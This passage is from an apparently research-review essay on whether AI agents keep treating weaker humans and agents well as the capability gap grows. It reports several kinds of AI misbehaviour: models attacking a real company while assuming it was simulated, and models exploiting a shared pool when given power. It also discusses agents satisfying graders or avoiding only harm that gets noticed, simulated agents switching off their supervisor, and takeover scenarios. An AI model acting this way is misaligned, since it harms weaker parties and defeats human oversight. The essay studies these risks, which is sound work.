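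An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it realised the target was real, but in most re-runs it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company and attacked anyway, because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right, so the result doesn't settle how they would treat real parties.

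The conditions were unusual, since the models were told to attack a computer and ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But the incidents weaken the common excuse that nobody gets hurt when an agent exploits simulated partners. That excuse holds only if the agent can tell real partners from simulated ones and its wish to finish the task doesn't influence its judgement.

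Even an honest belief that a partner is simulated may not justify harming it. Suppose an action would gain an agent 1 point but take 100 points from a real partner. If the agent is 95% sure that the partner is simulated, the expected harm is still 0.05 × 100 = 5 points, five times the gain. Designers would do better to train agents to treat simulated partners as if they might be real.

### People who exploit kind machines

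The opposite problem is that people may take advantage of a machine that treats them well. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, but cooperated less in return when this served their own interests.

The Trust game shows this most clearly. The first player can end the game at once, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses whether to give both players 70 points or to take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The first player has already cooperated by then, so mistrust can't be the reason a second player takes the 100 points.

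Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared the American results with new ones from Japan. The last column shows what an AI agent would earn on average by trusting people who behaved this way:

| Country | Second players who cooperated with a human | Second players who cooperated with an AI | Average points for an AI that trusts |
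|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% | 23.8 |
| Japan | 66% | 56% | 39.2 |

Trusting is worthwhile only if it earns more than the safe 30 points, which requires at least 43% of second players to cooperate. By this measure, an AI agent should trust the Japanese participants but not the American ones. In Japan, the difference in how people treated humans and AI agents was small enough to be due to chance.

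Feelings of guilt followed the same pattern. Participants who had exploited a cooperative AI agent rated their guilt on a scale from 0 to 6, averaging 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may not think of machines as something they can hurt. The Americans' attitude is understandable when only points are at stake, since a program has no use for them, but when an agent bargains for somebody, that person bears the losses.

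Exploiting machines can also do wider harm. Ophelia Deroy, the 2021 study's senior author, gives the example of drivers who refuse to let self-driving cars join the traffic. According to LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, she expects people to use a robot selfishly once they realise it will be "cooperative no matter what".

An agent that also looks after its own interests may get better treatment. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each round with a new partner. Some played with other people, and the rest with language-model agents that were selfish, always helpful, or fair. The fair agents balanced their own interests against the pair's, with slightly more weight on their own. Players exchanged messages before each round, and the people knew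 whether their partner was a machine.

People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with the helpful agents, and less still with the selfish ones. The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and people cooperated most with agents that did this occasionally. But the three kinds of agent also differed in other ways, so the broken promises may not have caused the cooperation, and the result doesn't mean that designers should train agents to break promises.

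Unconditional kindness sometimes works, however. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, people played repeatedly with the same preprogrammed partner. Compared with a partner that moved at random, one that always cooperated multiplied the odds that a person would cooperate by 2.34, and a tit-for-tat partner multiplied them by 2.53. People may be less inclined to exploit a partner they will meet again, even one that never retaliates.

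If an agent made all its good treatment conditional, weak partners would lose their protection, as they do under reciprocity. A designer could instead keep the limits on harm unconditional but let the agent withdraw extra help from people who abuse it. In the Trust game, an agent that no longer trusts someone who took everything can end the next game at once. That person still gets the safe 30 points but loses the chance of 70 or 100, and whoever the agent represents stops losing out.

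## Whether good treatment lasts as the capability gap widens

People who deal with an AI agent today can usually notice bad treatment, complain about it and stop using the agent. An agent that treats them well under these conditions may behave differently once they can no longer do these things. As the capability gap widens, the agent also gains options it never had in training, and its reasons for behaving well may disappear.

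Borah's shared-pool game shows how models with the same record can come apart. Besides equal players and kings, the experiment included a "boss", who moved last and saw what the others had taken, as a king does, but could take no more than $30 per round. The table covers five models that always preserved the pool when power was equal. It gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds:

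| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Testing these models only at equal power would not have distinguished them, and GPT-5 would have passed a test that went no further than the boss. Across all eleven models, the survival rate fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie about the pool. GPT-5's kings were not solely to blame, since on average they took about 37% of what the others had left, the same share as its bosses.

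### Four rules that fit the same record

Suppose a strong agent trains with partners that can retaliate, notice harm and offer something useful, while a grader scores how well it treats them. The agent treats them well in every episode. At least four rules would produce this behavior. The agent may care for its partners, whatever they can do for it or to it. It may reciprocate, treating a partner well only while the partner's response makes this worthwhile. It may avoid harm only when somebody would notice it. Or it may do whatever it expects the grader to score well.

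The rules make different predictions once the partner loses a power. Each column below removes one power and leaves the others in place:

| Rule | Partner can't retaliate | Partner can't notice harm | Partner has nothing to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for the partner | Treats it well | Treats it well | Treats it well |
| Reciprocate | Exploits it, unless it can withhold something useful | Exploits it in ways it can't see | Treats it well only while it can retaliate |
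| Avoid harm that gets noticed | Treats it well | Exploits it, unless someone else is watching | Treats it well |
| Satisfy the grader | Treats it well if it expects a grade | Treats it well if the grader would notice | Treats it well if it expects a grade |

More training data of the same kind can't distinguish between the four rules. If each starts with a probability of 25% and predicts good treatment in every episode, each will still be at 25% after a million episodes. A single test with a partner that can neither retaliate nor repay is more informative. If the agent treats that partner well, reciprocity is ruled out and the other three rules rise to a third each.

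The grader rule is the hardest to eliminate, because every training reward comes from some kind of grader. Hiding the grader helps only until the agent suspects there is one. The grader may also fall behind as the agent improves, so an agent that follows this rule could start exploiting weak partners while still being graded.

### A gap that already exists

AI already has a clear lead over people in persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people and leading AI models try to change participants' views on British policy issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated each human's persuasiveness,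 and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average.

The debaters did not do significantly better after the AI that had beaten them coached them. But when the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from volume, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed.

Compared with a conversation about something else, AI also raised donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. The effects on opinion mostly faded, however. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance.

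Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied was almost uncorrelated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05), and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. An agent that avoided only noticeable harm could therefore mislead people in such conversations without breaking its rule. The experiments don't show that the models wanted to exploit anyone, because the researchers had told them to persuade.

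### Training with partners who can never repay

The most direct remedy is for training to include partners that can never retaliate or return a favour. But if the reward counts only the agent's own score, the agent may learn to exploit these partners, just as agents trained by Weis and colleagues learned to extort a partner that couldn't learn between games.

Balogh (2026) proves in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* that swapping the labels "harm" and "no harm" does not change what an agent learns if neither its reward nor its inputs depend on which outcomes count as harm to others. When Balogh swapped every label in a simulation, training produced exactly the same policy.

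If the reward depends on the partner's welfare, or the agent is penalized for breaking a duty to its partner, then training with helpless partners would make reciprocity a poor way to earn reward. The agent might still learn only to satisfy the grader, or to be kind only to the type of helpless partner it met in training. A designer could make the second outcome less likely by varying the partners, for example by making some silent and others slow or confused. A partner that attacks but can't do damage would be especially useful, because the agent would have to treat it well without getting even friendliness in return.

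### Helping weaker AIs

A related proposal is to train models to help weaker AI models, in the hope that the habit will extend to humans. This would be inexpensive because weaker models are plentiful, and a developer can make the capability gap as wide as the available models allow.

Strong models sometimes help weak ones without such training. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes an experiment that paired GPT-4.1 with the smaller Qwen-3-30B in a board game where each player depended on the other's resources. When software enforced their contracts, GPT-4.1 raised the weaker model's score at its own expense, and their combined score stayed high. Without contracts, GPT-4.1 scored zero when it moved first, because Qwen refused trades that would have benefited both. Qwen also kept only 6% of its promises to pay for its partner. A strong model trained with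 such partners to maximize its own score might learn to distrust weak agents instead of helping them.

Even a model that learned to help weaker AIs might not extend this to people. Weaker AIs write much like the strong model, and their goals are often stated in a prompt, whereas people change their minds and sometimes resent help. The chess engines built for weak partners lost all their advantage when a partner about as strong as the ones they were used to made different kinds of mistakes. A model that valued having many well-treated AIs around could also create more of them, which wouldn't help humans. Developers could look for these problems early by training with some families of weak models and testing with others before they involve people.

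### Maternal instincts

In August 2025, Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton suggested that developers give AI "maternal instincts". He considers a baby's control over its mother the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects most AIs with this instinct to keep it, because they wouldn't want us to die.

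A baby can't retaliate and has little to offer, so Hinton is asking for the first rule in the table, care for the partner. He says what disposition training should produce, but not how to produce it. Balogh quotes him as answering "Not really" when someone asked in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun.

Balogh's own attempt uses a tiny simulated world. An agent, the "child", can work on its own task or bring water to thirsty people, and a "mother" network supervises it at first. The child earns 3 points for bringing water. If it loses 10 points for neglecting someone, it scores higher by neglecting them once its own task earns more than 3 + 10 = 13 points. Raising the penalty to 1,000 only moves this threshold to 1,003. A more capable agent can usually earn more from its own task, so a fixed penalty that works at one capability gap may be too small at a wider one.

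Balogh therefore uses a veto. Before the child chooses, software removes the harmful actions from its options, so it cannot choose them however large the reward. Networks with this veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. The veto must also cover actions that lead to harm later. If the only water is poisoned and time is short, working on another task does no immediate harm but leaves no time to fetch clean water.

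The guarantee requires a correct list of harms, an accurate model of what each action leads to, and a veto that nobody can alter. Balogh did not test a child more capable than its mother, and has no general proof that the child would choose to keep the veto. In a related result, a child that could switch off its supervisor benefited from doing so whenever the reward for helping was less than about 82% of the reward for its own task. In simulations with a reward of 3 for helping and 6 for its own task, the child often switched the supervisor off.

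Mothers are also an imperfect model because children grow up and close the gap, while the gap between people and AI may keep widening. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses Brian Christian's worry that powerful AI might "spoil" people and make them passive. On this view, good caregiving helps others become able to care and take part in life themselves, so an AI that met every need but left people unable to do anything would not be a good caregiver.

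### Being kind in case someone stronger exists

Another argument applies even to an agent that cares about no one else. If strong agents treat a weaker agent as well as it treated those weaker than itself, then an agent that might meet a stronger one has a selfish reason to treat weaker agents well.

Say that exploiting a weak partner would gain the agent 10 apples, while being exploited later would cost it 40. Let *p* be the probability that a stronger agent turns up, and *q* the probability that this stronger agent knows the record and follows the rule. Kindness pays when

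*p* × *q* × 40 > 10

which means that *pq* must exceed 0.25. With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.6, the product is 0.30 and kindness pays. If the agent becomes more capable and *p* falls to 0.4, the product is 0.24 and exploitation pays. Kindness also depends on what everyone else does. If all strong agents exploit weaker ones regardless of their record, *q* is zero and no agent gains by being the exception.

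In a version of the argument about AI takeover, an AI that had seized power might spare humanity in case a stronger party was testing it in a simulation. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and defends it against Nate Soares, who had argued that clever simulation arguments would not make a superintelligence submit.

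The argument fails in several situations:

- The agent becomes confident that nobody stronger exists, or that it isn't in a simulation. *Distinguishing test from training* asks readers to imagine that slow, individually dim aliens are putting a copy of their mind through nested simulations, and to consider how they would tell when they had reached the outside world. A superintelligence would probably find it easier to tell than they would.
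- The stronger party can't find out how the agent behaved, or judges it by something else. People running a simulation might have no interest in whether the AI spares humans.
- The agent cares too little about its own future, or has too much to gain now. If exploitation gained it 50 apples and the later loss were still 40, kindness wouldn't pay at any probability.
- The agents know who is strongest. The strongest has nobody to fear, so it has no selfish reason to follow the rule. The second strongest can work this out and has no reason either, and the same reasoning continues down the line.
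- The stronger party doesn't count humans among the agents whose treatment matters, much as few people judge a neighbour by how they treat ants.

Even when the argument works, the agent is only avoiding harm that someone stronger might notice, so weaker agents are protected only until it becomes sure that no one stronger would.

### The case against solipsistic AI

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (June 2026), Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues from Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue that the usual way of building AI is unlikely to produce cooperation, however capable the AI is. They call an approach *solipsistic* if it treats the world as a fixed source of feedback. In their opening example, competing AI booking agents make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty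 tables, even though every agent has done well by its own objective.

The mathematical argument splits the effect of a change in an agent's policy into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect of others' responses

Suppose an agent gains 3 points by pushing harder if everyone else carries on as before, but their responses take away 5. The agent gains 3 points in training if the others there don't respond, but loses 2 overall in real use. Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimisation self-undermining and argue that it gets worse as agents become more capable.

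The paper's proof assumes that others respond in ways that hurt the agent. If a weak partner can't respond, the second part is zero and the agent keeps its 3 points. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect selfish optimisation to fail among parties that can push back, but little reason to expect it to fail when the weaker party can't. Institutions could push back on the weaker party's behalf, and the paper calls for developers to treat institutions as part of AI design. It also points out that using AI can make people weaker, as when junior radiologists who train with AI annotations may never learn to catch the errors that the AI misses.

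Training cooperation directly, as developers already train models to be helpful and honest, may not be enough. Trivedi and colleagues argue that such training uses a fixed body of human feedback, while real users change in response to the model. A capable model may also learn to seem cooperative only when someone is evaluating it. These are cases of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. It threatens all the training proposals above, because an agent that learned to cooperate where cooperation benefited it may later be in conditions where it doesn't.

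Agents that keep learning after training could adjust to such changes. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that even a very capable agent could anticipate everyone's responses, since people also react to predictions about them, as traders do in financial markets. But continued learning is as dangerous for weak partners as it is helpful, because an agent that learns from its own results can discover who is unable to push back and then unlearn any kindness it learned in training.

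The source of an agent's feedback may matter more than whether it keeps learning. In one of Balogh's experiments, three agents inherited a rule about harm that was too cautious in one case and overlooked a real harm in another. The first agent's rule was frozen, so it kept both faults. The second could update its rule only from what happened to the people affected, and it corrected both. The third also learned from its own reward. It corrected the excess caution but exploited the gap in the rule in four runs out of five.

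Balogh also worked out that if part of such a rule's training signal always indicates that everything is fine, the rule starts to permit neglect when that part reaches 37.5% of the total, and poisoning when it reaches 50%. These figures apply only to Balogh's small world, but they suggest keeping the part of an agent that judges harm separate from the part that pursues reward.

### Train at small gaps, test at larger ones

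Researchers could train agents at small capability gaps and test whether they still treat weaker agents well at larger ones. No published study appears to have done this. Borah increased one player's power in steps but did not train any models. The bargaining study compared existing models and found a shift from fair to exploitative play, but it can't show which training methods would have prevented the shift.

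The experiment could use Harvest, with one strong agent and several weak ones. The strong agent would train with partners that pick apples up to two times more slowly. It would then be tested with partners 4, 8 and 16 times slower, with no further training. Separate groups of strong agents would each train on one objective: their own score, reciprocity through Advantage Alignment, the Nash product, a duty-based penalty or the weak agents' empowerment. In a second version, the agents would keep learning from their own score during the test, to show how quickly each kind of good treatment declines.

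A slower partner will pick fewer apples however well the strong agent treats it, so at each gap the researchers would need to compare the agent trained only at small gaps with both a selfish agent and an agent trained at that gap with the same method. Suppose the weak partner gets 5 apples a day with the selfish agent, 40 with the agent trained at that gap, and 26 with the agent trained only at small gaps (invented numbers). Then 60% of the good treatment has carried over, because (26 − 5)/(40 − 5) = 0.6.

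Removing the weak agents' powers one at a time, and then the strong agent's expectation of being scored, would help show which of the four rules the strong agent had learned. Researchers should test several gaps, because harm may not rise steadily as the gap widens. In Disempower-Grid, some assistants harmed bystanders less often when given more abilities.

A version with people could set the gap by changing the AI's writing speed, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Researchers could train a model to persuade people honestly at human speed, then let it write at full speed and check whether it makes more false claims. They would have to check the claims themselves, since the participants probably wouldn't notice the false ones. A method that fails when the AI has 16 times its partner's ability would be a poor choice for wider gaps, though success at 16 times would not guarantee good behaviour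 at 1,000 times.
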